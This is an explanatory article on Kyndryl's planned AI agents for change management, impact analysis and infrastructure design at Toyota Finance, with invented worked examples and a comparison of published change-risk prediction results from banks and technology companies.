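# Kyndryl's AI agents in Toyota Finance's live IT operations

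## Who are the companies, and what does running a company's IT involve?

Kyndryl is an American company that runs computer systems for other organisations. In October 2026, Kyndryl and Toyota Systems, the Toyota group's IT company, announced that AI agents would work in the live systems of Toyota Finance, the group's car-finance and credit-card company in Japan. An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work through a task in several steps, looking things up and using tools. Much of the work these agents are meant to do is checking what a change to a server or network could break, which has to be done before engineers make the change.

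### The three companies

Kyndryl is the infrastructure services business that IBM spun out in 2021, according to Dina (2026) in *Kyndryl will run AI agents inside Toyota Finance's live IT operations*. Infrastructure means the servers, storage, networks and rented cloud computing that a company's applications run on. A bank's or carmaker's customers notice it only when it fails. In the release that launched its Agentic Service Management, Kyndryl (2026) claims thousands of customers in more than 60 countries and calls itself the world's largest provider of infrastructure services.

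Kyndryl's business is older than its name. Kyndryl Japan Technology Service, a Japanese affiliate, says it started in September 2021, when five IBM Japan group companies split off their managed-infrastructure businesses and combined them. Kyndryl's 2024 customer story *AIOpsと自動化でITの運用を変革する* describes a partnership of more than 20 years with Mitsubishi Motors, most of which must have been under IBM.

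Toyota Systems is the in-house side of the project. It came from a merger of three companies, which Toyota (2018) announced for 1 January 2019. One developed core business systems, one installed and ran networks and infrastructure, and one built software for design and manufacturing. Toyota Systems has more employees than Toyota Finance. City of Nagoya's *子育て支援企業の情報*, a sheet on family-friendly employers, lists 2,940 in December 2025, about three quarters of them in Nagoya.

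Toyota Finance opened in 1989 to take over Toyota Motor's support for dealers who sold cars on instalments. According to its Japanese annual securities report, the *有価証券報告書* (2026), it now also guarantees car loans, lends to dealers, leases trucks and other vehicles, acts as an insurance agent and issues credit cards. The cards include the TS CUBIC card, which Toyota dealers offer, and the ENEOS card, which drivers can apply for at petrol stations. At the end of March 2026 Toyota Finance and its subsidiaries had 2,284 employees and assets of ¥5.0 trillion.

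Toyota Finance's card and car businesses place different demands on its systems. Card spending made up ¥7.1 trillion (about ¥19 billion a day) of the ¥9.9 trillion in business it handled in the year to March 2026, and consists of many small payments. Car credit and guarantees account for three quarters of the money outstanding, and are large contracts that require monthly collections for years. The group spent ¥28.6 billion on computing that year, compared with ¥11.3 billion on salaries and allowances.

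Toyota Finance belongs to Toyota Financial Services, a holding company owned by Toyota Motor that also has finance businesses abroad. Two of these, Toyota Motor Credit Corporation in the United States and Toyota Finance Australia, date from 1982, according to *Financial Services*, a chapter of Toyota's company history. Their names are similar to Toyota Finance's, but they are separate companies, and the October announcement does not concern them. Toyota Finance's customers are nearly all in Japan, though it has a small subsidiary in Vietnam.

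If Toyota Finance's card systems failed, shoppers could have their cards refused at the till. If its credit-check systems failed, dealers could not complete instalment sales. A fault in the collection systems could leave repayments uncollected or take them twice. Toyota Finance tells investors that it depends heavily on computers. The risks it names include stoppages, malfunctions and operating mistakes by its own staff or outsiders, which could leak or destroy personal data or put errors into the figures that managers rely on. It keeps a crisis manual for system stoppages and a separate data centre for disasters. It also says that the Japanese state classes the credit business as critical infrastructure.

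### An ordinary week of IT operations

Many large companies pay an outside provider to run some or all of their infrastructure. The provider's engineers often work remotely. Kyndryl and Mitsubishi Motors, for example, set out to merge teams and procedures that had differed from site to site, so that engineers could operate the sites remotely. Contracts differ over who does what, but the work itself is much the same everywhere. The following example describes a week at an invented lender similar to Toyota Finance.

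The engineers look after the lender's production environment, the live systems that the business depends on. Monitoring software collects measurements such as disk space and response times from every server. On Monday morning, it raises an alert because one disk is 85% full. A small program deletes old log files, and the alert clears before anyone has looked at it, as many alerts do.

An incident, which is an unplanned interruption or loss of quality in an IT service, occurs on Tuesday. Card approvals are taking nine seconds instead of one. An operator opens a ticket, the record used by each person who works on the problem, and turns to the runbook, which gives written step-by-step instructions for a routine or emergency operation. Following it, the operator restarts one of the two servers that share the load, and approvals speed up again. Finding out why the server slowed down is a separate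 job, which takes another engineer until Thursday and ends with a proposal to change a setting.

Wednesday is for maintenance. Someone checks that Tuesday night's backup can restore the data, and someone else renews a security certificate that would have expired on Friday. A software maker has also published patches that the engineers must install soon. On Thursday, engineers and managers review the changes proposed for the coming days, and the engineers make them over the weekend, at hours when few customers are using the systems.

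Business decisions also lead to IT changes. In July 2023 Toyota Finance introduced a new kind of car credit, under which it buys the instalment debts from dealers, and in March 2026 its board agreed to absorb a subsidiary, Daihatsu Credit, on 1 October. Both decisions must have required some changes to the computer systems.

### One change, from proposal to final check

Change management is the procedure for proposing, reviewing, approving, scheduling and checking changes to live IT systems. The details vary by company, but one of Wednesday's patches can serve as a typical example.

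The patch closes a security hole in the database that holds the lender's instalment contracts. Installing it should take ten minutes, but the database has to restart, and nothing that relies on it will work in the meantime. An engineer writes a change request, the proposal for this one change. It sets out the steps, the timing (Sunday the 1st, between 02:00 and 04:00) and a plan for undoing the work if it goes wrong.

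The engineer then does an impact analysis, which means working out which other systems and business processes the change could affect. The starting point is the configuration database, which records an organisation's IT components and how they depend on one another. It shows that three things rely on the contract database: the application dealers use to prepare quotations, the call centre's screens, and a nightly job that writes the file of direct debits for the banks. Nobody uses the first two at 02:00, and the job calendar shows the third finishing by 01:00, so the window looks free.

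On the first of each month, the operators hold the debit job until the accountants have closed the previous month, so it can run past 03:00. Restarting the database at 02:15 that night would stop the job halfway and leave some customers' payments out of the file. The calendar doesn't show the delay, but the job's runbook has a note about it, and an engineer who has worked through a dozen month-ends knows about it already.

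Kyndryl (2026), in an article on introducing AI agents, uses this dependence as its main example. It argues that impact analysis for even a single task has traditionally depended on experienced engineers, and that companies rely on fewer and fewer people who understand how their critical systems work. Kyndryl sells a remedy, so it has reason to stress the problem. But the problem is familiar, because a configuration database is accurate only if people keep it up to date.

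After the analysis, a second engineer reviews the steps, and a manager or committee decides whether to approve the request. At a lender, someone from the business side may also have to agree. In this case, the reviewer remembers the debit job and sends the request back, and the engineer moves the work to Sunday the 8th. A rehearsal on a test system then shows that the installation takes 25 minutes rather than ten.

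At 02:00 on the 8th, the engineer follows a runbook to make a fresh backup, stop the applications, install the patch and restart the database. Restoring the old version would take about 40 minutes, so the plan is to start restoring it if the database is not responding by 03:15. The database responds at 02:31. The engineer then runs a trial quotation, watches the monitoring screens for half an hour, and checks on Monday that dealers are working normally. Finally, the engineer enters the new version in the configuration database and closes the request. People skip this step when they are tired, which leaves an incorrect record for the next impact analysis.

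Some changes don't go through the full process. Managers usually approve small, frequent changes in advance as a class, and in an emergency a manager may approve a change by telephone and leave the paperwork until the next morning.

### The same check, by script and by agent

Monday's log-file program was scripted automation, software that carries out pre-written steps when a set condition is met. Engineers could also script part of the patch request. For example, a program could check whether the proposed time in each new request is free.

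The script takes the start and end times from the request form, finds every job in the job calendar that uses the same database, and compares the hours. If two entries overlap, it prints a warning. Otherwise, it marks the request as clear. It runs in under a second, costs almost nothing, and gives the same answer every time. For Sunday the 1st, that answer is "clear", because the calendar lists the debit job as finishing by 01:00. The script doesn't open runbooks. A programmer who had heard of the problem could add a rule for the first of the month, but the next exception would need another rule.

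An AI agent starts with an instruction in ordinary language, such as "check whether anything conflicts with this change", and a set of tools, which here might be searches of the configuration database, the calendar and the runbooks. The language model produces a first step, such as a search for anything that relies on the contract database. The surrounding software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step, until it produces a final answer. Nobody sets the order of the steps in advance. If a search returns the debit job's runbook, the model's input then includes the note about month-ends, and the agent can report that the job may still be running at 02:15 and cite the passage.

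That is what happens when the agent works well. It may instead stop after checking the calendar, or find the note and misread it, and it may take a different route on a second run. It is also slower than the script and costs more to run. The script is the better tool when the rule is simple and the data are clean.

Most of what Kyndryl automates is still scripted. Xerxes Cooper, who leads Kyndryl's delivery organisation, the part that runs customers' systems, writes in the May 2026 article *Beyond automation* that the company runs 200 million automations a month, and calls them "automatic, preprogrammed decisions". The company's April release gives nearly the same figure and adds that the automations run through more than 8,000 certified playbooks, which are roughly runbooks that a machine can execute. That comes to about 25,000 runs per playbook per month, or 77 a second across all customers,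 which suggests small, repetitive jobs like clearing out log files. Neither text defines what counts as one automation, and Cooper gives no calculation for the claim that they save customers billions of dollars. The figure shows that Kyndryl has long let software act on live systems without a person at each step, but it doesn't measure how much the company's AI agents do.

Cooper argues that fixed rules cannot cover every case because real IT environments are messy. A large company uses dozens of tools from different makers, on a combination of hardware and software that no other company has, and it cannot rebuild all of that overnight. The Mitsubishi Motors project faced the same difficulty. The two companies there decided to standardise the design of the systems as well as automate them, since engineers can seldom reuse a script when every system differs. Standardising makes the systems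 uniform enough for fixed rules to work, while agents can cope with some of the variety. Cooper says agents can take in the context, interpret signals, look up documentation, suggest actions and coordinate work across tools, much as in the debit-job example. He writes that people still set the limits and hold the responsibility, and he concedes that agents can behave in "non-deterministic ways", so ordinary monitoring is not enough.

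A company can use both by making the calendar script one of the agent's tools, so that fixed code compares the hours and the model handles the runbooks. Kyndryl describes its own agents as an addition to its existing automation.

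## What was announced, and what was left out?

In October 2026, Kyndryl and Toyota Systems announced that they will apply the Kyndryl Agentic AI Framework to Toyota Finance's change management, impact analysis and infrastructure design (deciding how to arrange and configure servers, networks, storage and cloud services). The framework is Kyndryl's set of methods and software for building, running and governing AI agents. The agents will work in the production environment, using Toyota Finance's own rules, runbooks and operational schedules. Their stated purpose is to flag inconsistencies and risks.

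These details come from Dina's 14 October report for The Next Web, a technology news site. The report links to a release on Kyndryl's website. Toyota Systems does not seem to have published its own statement in Japanese or English. Dina mostly paraphrases the companies, so it would be risky to read much into single words. "Flag", for instance, could be the companies' word or Dina's.

### What the agents will work from

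A lender's rules might forbid restarts at month-end or require two people to review any change to a payment system. Its schedules show when jobs run and when engineers may work on the systems. An inconsistency is then a mismatch between two of these sources, or between one of them and a proposed change. For example, the invented lender's runbook included the month-end delay to its debit job, but the job calendar did not.

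Risks are harder to find, because a change can be dangerous even when the documents agree with one another. For example, an old server might take half an hour to restart, and nobody wrote that down. To flag a risk, an agent has to estimate what could go wrong and how much it would matter. It will miss problems if it flags too little, but engineers stop reading the warnings if it flags too much. The companies have not explained what threshold they will use.

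The list of materials omits the configuration database, the usual starting point for impact analysis. The companies may have shortened the list, or the agents may reach the database another way. If the agents had only rules, runbooks and schedules, they could still catch many timing conflicts, but they would miss any dependency not recorded in those sources, and their "impact analysis" would be narrower than the name suggests.

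### Advising, preparing and carrying out

"Running agents in live operations" could describe three quite different arrangements, as the example of the invented lender's database patch shows.

An agent may only read live data and advise. Its account can open the calendar and the runbooks but cannot change anything, and it produces a message such as "the debit job may still be running at 02:15". An engineer then decides what to do. Hitachi says that in its IT operations work with NTT Docomo, a Japanese mobile operator, the AI shows the grounds for its answer and people make the final decision. Hitachi presents this as a response to two obstacles: experienced staff have knowledge that they have never written down, and language models sometimes state false things with confidence.

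An agent may also prepare changes for people to approve. For the patch, it would write the whole change request for an engineer to read and sign off. Toyota Finance already uses agents in a similar way in customer support, according to Washinmura's *Toyota Finance Increases Customer Support Efficiency by 3x Using UiPath AI Agents* (2026), a summary of a press release. UiPath makes automation software. When a customer emails an inquiry, scripted robots collect the relevant data from existing systems, an AI agent drafts a reply, and a member of staff reviews it. The time per inquiry fell from 13 minutes to four. A bad draft does little harm there if the reviewer notices it.

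Or an agent may carry out changes itself. It would then have an account that can stop the applications, install the patch and restart the database at 02:00, perhaps while the engineer is asleep. In *From infrastructure as code to autonomous infrastructure operations*, an article from IBM, Ross (2026) writes that agents are starting to set up computing resources, respond to incidents and run repair procedures, but that most companies' ways of running infrastructure were not designed for this.

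If an advising agent overlooks the debit job, the reviewer may still remember it, as happened in the example. But if the agent has full permissions, the restart does the damage before anyone has looked.

Preparing a change can differ little from carrying it out, though. Many engineers now describe servers and networks in text files that software reads and applies, a practice called infrastructure as code. If an agent writes such a file and an engineer approves it with one click, the agent has done nearly all of the work, and the approval is only as useful as the engineer's review of the file. Where managers have approved routine changes in advance, an agent might need a signature only for unusual ones.

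### Which of these does the wording support?

The best-supported reading is that the agents give advice. Flagging a risk leaves the decision to someone else, and an adviser would want to read rules, runbooks and schedules. Impact analysis also suggests an advisory role, because it produces a finding about a change without altering the server.

The other two areas of work are less clear. Change management runs from the first draft of a request to the final check after the work, so an agent could take part at almost any step. The term could cover an agent that advises by reviewing requests, one that prepares changes by writing requests, or one that carries out the changes.

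Infrastructure design could mean checking an engineer's design against the rules or producing one. Kyndryl's customer story *クラウドに整備された共通開発プラットフォームでのシステム設計を支援するAIエージェント環境を構築* describes related work in Japan with an unnamed manufacturer, whose developers were moving their applications to a shared cloud platform. The manufacturer had fixed most of the technical choices on the old systems, but the new platform required developers to think about network layout, security restrictions and which cloud services to use. Kyndryl and the manufacturer set up a team to help them, but as projects multiplied, it sometimes took nearly a month to get from a first question to a working environment. The two companies then turned to AI agents that developers could consult in conversation, aiming for developers to eventually complete designs by themselves.

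In the manufacturer's project, the agent helps a human designer. "Infrastructure design" at Toyota Finance may involve something similar, which is a reasonable guess but unconfirmed. The manufacturer's project was mainly about designing applications, and helping a developer choose a cloud service is fairly different from planning the systems a card business runs on.

The phrase "production environment" can mean either that the agents have access to the live systems or that staff use them for real work rather than trying them out. Dina uses the second meaning, calling production the step that most such projects never reach and comparing it with the fate of Amazon's agent prototypes. In that sense, an agent that only reads runbooks would be in production if engineers relied on it every day. The phrase therefore suggests that the companies intend more than a demonstration, but it gives almost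 no information about what the agents are allowed to change.

The descriptions of human control also don't show how much the agents do on their own. Dina reports that Toyota Systems' head of finance IT called the approach jidoka, Toyota's principle that a machine should stop when it detects something abnormal so that a person can deal with it. That could describe an agent that warns engineers or one that works alone until it meets a problem. Kyndryl also sells policy as code, introduced in a February release (Kyndryl, 2026), in which software automatically enforces rules on each action an agent attempts. Such an action could be a restart or just a search.

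Kyndryl's general marketing goes further than its wording about Toyota Finance. In April the company launched Agentic Service Management to help customers move to "autonomous, AI-driven workflows", according to Tech Newsday's *Kyndryl launches agentic AI framework to help enterprises bridge operations gap* (2026). Cooper also describes managed IT services as moving towards autonomous operations. However, the uses he lists for agents in modernisation projects are mapping dependencies, converting code and writing documentation, all of which people can check before anything goes live. Kyndryl's scripted automations already alter customers' systems, so the company has the technical means to let an agent do the same.

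But Kyndryl's ability to provide a capability is poor evidence that Toyota Finance has allowed it, especially as the lender has told investors how much it fears system stoppages. The agents will most likely advise, and they may also draft requests or designs for engineers to approve. The published wording neither confirms nor rules out that they will be able to alter a live system. Their permissions may also differ between the three areas of work, or widen later if the first months go well.

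### The blanks

| Item | Public information |
|---|---|
| Areas of work | Change management, infrastructure design, impact analysis |
| Material the agents use | Toyota Finance's rules, runbooks and operational schedules |
| Stated job | Flagging inconsistencies and risks |
| Contract value | None |
| Start date | None |
| Number of agents | None reported |
| Underlying model | None reported |
| Permission to make changes | None reported |
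| Measured results | None |

Dina states that the companies disclosed no contract value, timeline or measured result. The other three omissions are less certain, because the coverage only fails to mention those details.

Without a contract value, outsiders cannot judge the size of the project. Toyota Finance and its subsidiaries spend ¥28.6 billion a year on computing. A ¥30 million project would be about a thousandth of that, an amount a company might spend to test an idea. A ¥3 billion project would be about a tenth, and would mean a serious change in how the group runs its systems.

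The companies give no start date and describe the whole project in the future tense, so the agents had probably not started work in October and may not start for some time. Kyndryl's Agentic Service Management includes assessments, governance models and implementation blueprints as well as software. If the Toyota Finance project follows a similar course, engineers could spend months preparing before an agent reads its first change request.

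Outsiders would learn more from the choice of language model than from the number of agents. Developers can split one job among five agents or give it all to one, and they may use the same model either way. Models differ in how reliably they follow long documents and how often they guess. At a lender, the choice of model may also affect whether the text of internal runbooks leaves the company's network.

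The most serious omission is whether the agents have permission to make changes, since that determines how much harm a wrong answer could do on its own. The companies could say this in one sentence without revealing anything about price or security. They may have left it out because they have not decided yet, or because "agents in production" attracts more attention than a description of more limited work, such as checking paperwork.

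The lack of results is understandable because the project has only just been announced. Toyota Finance's email project does have a published result, a saving of nine minutes per inquiry, which would come to 450 hours a month at 3,000 inquiries. (Washinmura gives the volume only as "thousands".) But that saving doesn't show how often staff had to rewrite a draft or how many errors reached customers. For agents that check changes, time saved would be an even weaker measure. A useful result would include the share of real conflicts the agents caught, the number of false alarms, and whether fewer changes went wrong than before.

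### News since October

No further news of the Toyota Finance project seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Kyndryl said a lot about AI in those weeks, but it was about its business in general.

On 4 November, Kyndryl's chief executive, Martin Schroeter, told financial analysts that customers' wish to modernise their systems was creating opportunities in several lines of business, including agentic AI. *Kyndryl CEO* (Kovar, 2026) reports that he described customers as balancing transformation with stability. Five days later, Kyndryl (2026) announced a wider partnership with ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle tickets and change requests. The release promotes a product called Kyndryl Autonomous Operations, but it is unknown whether Toyota Finance will use it.

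The boldest claim came on 26 November, when Business Standard's *Kyndryl delivery head says AI is creating new deep-domain engineering roles* (2026) reported that agents are taking over routine execution, freeing engineers to redesign processes and learn more about customers' businesses. If that becomes normal across Kyndryl's customers, the company will have a reason to propose it to Toyota Finance too. This would be a larger step than flagging risks, and Toyota Finance would have to agree.

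The lack of news about the project itself means little so far, because less than eight weeks passed between Dina's report and early December. A lender that is careful with its live systems could easily spend that long deciding which documents the agents may read.

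## How can AI agents check a change to IT systems or help design them?

An agent doing impact analysis reads the change request, finds the components to be changed and follows their dependencies. It then looks up runbooks and past incidents, compares the timing with the schedules, and reports the risks with its reasons. Any of these six steps can go wrong, and a mistake in one carries over into the next. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 74% of the time.

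### A patch that meets a billing run

In this invented example, the lender from the earlier sections wants to install a security patch on its customer database, which holds names, addresses and bank details. An engineer submits a change request proposing to do the work on Saturday the 31st, from 23:00 to 23:45, and expects the database to be down for 20 minutes. The engineer has entered "none" under "effect on customers".

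The agent starts by extracting the facts from the request: which database, which hours, how long it will be down and how to undo the work. If the request is vague, the analysis can go wrong from the start. For example, the lender may have two customer databases and the engineer may not say which one will change. Engineers may also play down the risk. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the Royal Bank of Canada, where the person requesting a change fills in a risk questionnaire. People who know how it is scored can shape their answers, and the bank rated most changes as low risk, including some that later caused incidents. The agent should therefore check an engineer's claim that a change carries no risk before relying on it.

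Next, the agent searches the configuration database for the components involved and finds the customer database, its server and a standby copy. If engineers had moved the database to another server without updating the record, the agent would be analysing the wrong machine. Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Change*, report a similar weakness at the Dutch bank ING, whose existing risk score depends on what people enter in change tickets and the configuration database. They wanted to use the field that identifies the product a change belongs to, but it was blank in about half the records.

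The third step is to follow the dependencies. Only a lookup service, which other programs use to fetch customer details, relies directly on the customer database. The lookup service supplies the card website, the call centre and the monthly billing run, which needs an address and a bank account for every cardholder. An agent that stopped after one link would miss the billing run. But it can't follow every link. If each component had five others relying on it, three steps would lead to 155 components, most of them irrelevant.

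Undocumented dependencies are harder to find. Suppose a developer connected the billing run to the lookup service last year and never recorded it. The agent's search would return nothing, just as it would if no dependency existed. According to *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025), mapping dependencies by hand quickly becomes impractical as systems grow and drift from their original design, and some have thousands of interacting services. Software that observes which programs call each other can fill many of the gaps, but it would find a monthly billing run only if its records covered a month-end.

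An agent can miss information in a good network map if it queries the map badly. Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026), in *Aether*, built a set of agents at the network-equipment maker Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom to check network changes against a detailed map of the network. One agent turned questions into database searches and gave complete answers in most cases. But the map sometimes stored the same kind of fact in several places, and the agent often looked in an empty one without trying the others.

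In the fourth step, the agent looks for runbooks and past incidents. A search for exact words would miss a ticket that describes the same problem differently, so the Royal Bank of Canada's system combines two searches of old change requests. One ranks them by similarity of meaning and the other by shared words. The system then gives each old request a score:

0.4 ÷ (60 + rank by meaning) + 0.6 ÷ (60 + rank by words)

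A request that ranks first by meaning and fifth by shared words scores about 0.016. One that ranks first by meaning but isn't in the shared-words list scores about 0.007. Shared words count for more than meaning because application names and technical terms were especially useful. The system multiplies each score by points for the severity of any incident that followed, then adds up the results for the 100 most similar requests. A language-model agent could use the same search but read the text of the tickets it finds.

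At the invented lender, the search finds an incident from two years ago. The lookup service failed for 12 minutes during a billing run, and the run skipped 3,100 cardholders without stopping. This gives the agent evidence of what the patch could do. The agent would have missed the incident if nobody had written it up or if the archive had been out of date. An archive can fall out of date if it needs manual updates, as the Royal Bank of Canada's does.

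The fifth step compares the times. The job calendar lists the billing run from 20:00 to 22:30 on the last day of the month, so it should end half an hour before the patch starts. But a note in the runbook says that on weekends the run waits for a file from the card network, which arrives at 22:00. The 31st is a Saturday, so the run will end at about 00:30 and the patch will interrupt it. The agent has to notice the note, work out the weekday and shift the whole run by two hours. A date calculator would help it work out the weekday and the new times more reliably.

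Finally, the agent writes its report. A useful report would state that the billing run will probably be using the lookup service at 23:00, cite the runbook note and the old incident, suggest making the change at 03:00 on Sunday instead, and list what the agent couldn't check. A reviewer could confirm the conflict in a few minutes by opening the two documents. If the report gave only a rating of "high risk", the reviewer would have to repeat the search.

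Engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, also want to know why software rates their changes as risky. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) highlighted the parts of a change to which their language model gave the most weight. In changes that had caused outages, the two top-ranked blocks made up about a quarter of the changed lines and included the faulty lines 54% of the time. Engineers using the tool sent 48 negative responses and seven positive ones. Only 17 of the negative responses included a comment, and some of these complained that the tool highlighted test files or standard code that appears everywhere. The team had avoided written explanations because a language model might invent them. An agent that cites a runbook can also misread it, but the reviewer can check the passage.

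### How many warnings would be right?

Reviewers also need to know how often the agent is right. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed changes would cause an incident, and that the agent catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cause an incident | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

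The agent judges 90% of changes correctly, but only 16 of its 114 warnings, about one in seven, are right. Harmless changes are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false warnings than correct ones.

The warnings are still informative, because a flagged change has a 14% chance of causing an incident, compared with 2% for changes in general. If an engineer spent 20 extra minutes on each warning, all 114 would take 38 hours, or less than two and a half hours per real problem. That is worth the time if the problem is a failed billing run. At the Royal Bank of Canada, about four people each spend roughly ten minutes reviewing a change, which would come to 667 hours for 1,000 changes.

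Keeping reviewers attentive is harder. With these numbers, there is a better than one in five chance that ten warnings in a row are false. An engineer who has just dismissed ten false warnings may dismiss the eleventh without opening the runbook, even if it is correct.

The four missed changes were among 886 that were not flagged. An unflagged change therefore has a risk of about 0.5%, which is lower than average but not zero. A company could save nearly 600 hours, most of the potential savings, by no longer reviewing unflagged changes, but then nobody would notice the four bad ones before they went live.

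Reducing false alarms would improve the reliability of the warnings most. If the agent wrongly flagged 2% of harmless changes instead of 10%, it would raise about 36 warnings, 16 of them correct. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% would add only three correct warnings to the original 114.

### Results from banks and technology companies

Published systems differ widely in how many risky changes they miss and how many safe ones they flag. The Royal Bank of Canada's system is a conventional classifier, a program that learns from past examples to sort changes into risky and safe. It uses 28 measurements, such as how important an application is and how many others depend on it, along with the search score described above. In a test on 203 changes, it caught 22 of the 35 that had caused major incidents (63%) and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 168. The questionnaire caught about 20% of the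 changes that caused major incidents.

Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, compared two ways of using language models to identify risky code changes at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. Their dataset contained 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. In one approach, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each change, with its description and some business context, and judged the risk directly. In the other, an older Claude model measured features of the code, such as its complexity, and a trained classifier used them to judge the risk. The two approaches caught nearly the same share of risky changes, but the classifier raised far fewer false alarms.

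At Meta, a language model trained on the company's past changes ranks new ones by risk. About two changes in 1,000 cause an outage, and the tenth the model ranks riskiest includes over 40% of those harmful changes. For the simpler statistical model in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), an earlier paper from Meta, the riskiest tenth included 28%.

The agents from Cisco and Swisscom come closest to the invented example. One assesses the impact of a change, another plans tests, and a third runs them on a simulated copy of the network. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, and tried the agents on a sound and a faulty version of each of eight kinds of change.

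These results are hard to compare directly because harmful changes were common in some tests and rare in others. The last column of the table therefore shows how many warnings would be right if 2% of changes were harmful, as in the example. This assumes that each system's error rates would stay the same.

| System | Harmful changes in the data | Harmful changes caught | Warnings that were right | Right if 2% were harmful |
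|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Canada, classifier (Arulpragasam and colleagues) | 17% | 63% | 55% | 11% |
| Prime Video, language model alone (Kurup and colleagues) | 5% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Prime Video, classifier (Kurup and colleagues) | 5% | 79% | 93% | 83% |
| Meta, riskiest tenth (Liu and colleagues) | 0.2% | Over 40% | About 1% | About 8% |
| Cisco and Swisscom, agents (Auge and colleagues) | 50% | 94% | 64% | About 3% |

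Except for the Prime Video classifier, the systems would do no better than the illustrative agent. The Cisco and Swisscom agents caught nearly everything partly because they flagged so many changes, including more than half of the sound ones. Many of these false alarms came from tests that needed data the network map didn't have.

The Royal Bank of Canada's 55% would probably fall further in daily use. The bank found only about 183 changes that had caused major incidents in five and a half years, or 33 a year. If it made 100,000 changes a year, about one warning in 500 would be right at the test's error rates. This estimate may be too low, because some of the changes the test counted as harmless had caused minor incidents and were presumably harder to tell apart from those that caused major ones.

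The Prime Video classifier looks much better, but it hasn't yet been shown to work in live use, which the researchers planned to test next. They mixed older and newer changes when they trained and tested it, so it could learn from changes made after the ones it was classifying. Their language model also had a harder task than an agent would, because it couldn't search runbooks or follow dependencies.

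ING's results suggest that records alone are a poor way to predict which changes are risky. Kapel and colleagues studied 175,000 changes from one year, of which 2.4% caused serious incidents. Only 4% of the warnings from the bank's existing rules were correct, and 2% to 5% of those from three classifiers, which is hardly better than picking changes at random. They recommend using the scores to rank changes for closer attention, because a yes-or-no prediction would produce too many false alarms.

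Both banks decided against using language models for the scoring itself. Arulpragasam and colleagues considered one because much of the useful information is in free text, but the same request could receive a different score on a second run, and nobody could trace how the model had reached it. They regard both problems as unacceptable at a regulated bank. This objection is weaker for an agent that reports a specific conflict, because an auditor can check whether the billing run overlaps with the patch, even if the agent's wording varies. If Toyota Finance also wanted a risk score, it could use a classifier for that.

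### The 2023 stoppage at Toyota's plants

In August 2023, database maintenance stopped Toyota's car production in Japan. TechRadar's *Toyota suffered a major outage after its servers ran out of storage* reports that 28 assembly lines across all 14 plants stopped. The system that failed handled parts orders for the factories and was unrelated to Toyota Finance's lending.

According to Toyota, the trouble began with regular maintenance on 27 August, which involved deleting and reorganising data that had built up in a database. The disk ran out of space and the system stopped. The backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so Toyota could not switch to it. On 29 August staff moved the data to a server with more capacity, and the plants restarted the next day.

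Deleting data can temporarily fill a disk. Toyota hasn't explained exactly how this happened, but many databases log deletions so that they can reverse them, and reorganising a table often means writing a new copy before removing the old one. Suppose a 600 GB table will shrink to 450 GB, and the disk has 400 GB free. The job would free 150 GB if it finished, but it fails because the new copy doesn't fit.

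To predict the stoppage, an agent would have needed to know how much space was free that night, which it could get from monitoring software. It would also have needed to know how much space the job would need at its peak, which might be in the database's manual or the records of earlier maintenance. Finally, it would have needed to know that the backup shared the system's weakness and that the plants couldn't work without parts orders, both of which should be in the configuration database.

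Most of the steps in the billing-run example would have helped little. Toyota didn't mention a clash with another job, so comparing schedules would probably have found nothing. Past incidents might have been misleading, because regular maintenance that has gone well before looks safe. If managers had approved the work in advance as routine, an agent that checked only new change requests might never have seen it.

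An agent could still have helped by reading the maintenance instructions and asking what would happen if the disk filled up. A full disk is a well-known cause of database failures, so a language model could plausibly raise it. If the instructions had no step for checking free space, the agent could recommend one. A script would then be better than the agent at running that check. It would compare two numbers and stop the maintenance from starting if the disk was too full.

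The risk of running out of disk space is easier to see in hindsight. Before the failure, it would have been one of many things that could go wrong, and an agent that listed them all would have raised mostly false alarms. With only rules, runbooks and schedules, an agent at Toyota Finance could notice that a runbook lacked a disk check, but not that the disk was nearly full.

### From requirements to a design

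Design support comes before anyone has a specific change to check. When someone needs a new system, the agent helps to choose the servers, networks and cloud services for it.

In Kyndryl's customer story about the unnamed Japanese manufacturer, a developer describes the desired system in ordinary words, using templates for common cases such as moving an old application to the cloud. The agent then sets out several possible designs with their pros and cons, and recommends one. For example, the application could run in containers, which are self-contained packages of software, or on a service where the cloud provider manages the servers. Once the developer has chosen a design, the agent drafts an outline of it with the reasons for using each service, a diagram and an estimated monthly cost.

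The agent's instructions include the manufacturer's own security and network rules, along with some unwritten knowledge that Kyndryl's engineers had picked up while building and running the platform. To build the agent, the engineers split the work into small tasks and tested whether the outputs of one fitted the inputs of the next. After several months of trials, they produced a prototype in two months and then improved it in cycles of about two weeks.

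Kyndryl says the time from a first question to a working environment fell from about a month to about a week. It also says the hours spent on design and review halved, though it was still working out the details. The agent was in a pilot at the time. The story doesn't include the number of projects or how many designs later proved faulty, so the figures measure only speed. Kyndryl also claims that users needn't worry about designs that break company rules, as they might with a general chatbot, but it gives no error rate.

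In *What really happens when organizations introduce AI agents*, Kyndryl's July article on the dependence on experienced engineers, Tamura (2026) describes agents that Kyndryl introduced for impact analysis and design at a manufacturing customer, again unnamed. Tamura reports "measurable improvements" in the speed and quality of decisions but gives no measurements. A member of the project team says that "documented knowledge alone is not enough" and that the agents also needed to know the business context.

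The two texts may describe the same customer, since in both, experienced staff remark that the AI's option was better than their own or one they hadn't considered. They therefore shouldn't count as two independent successes. Neither text links the customer to Toyota.

Setting out options with reasons can help less experienced staff learn why one design suits a case better than another. But a language model can write a convincing list of advantages without checking whether the design will work. *Assistants, Not Architects* (2026) makes this argument about networked systems. A design has to balance aims such as speed, cost and ease of maintenance, and its parts affect each other in ways that no list of good practices covers. Engineers also need to see the assumptions behind a recommendation.

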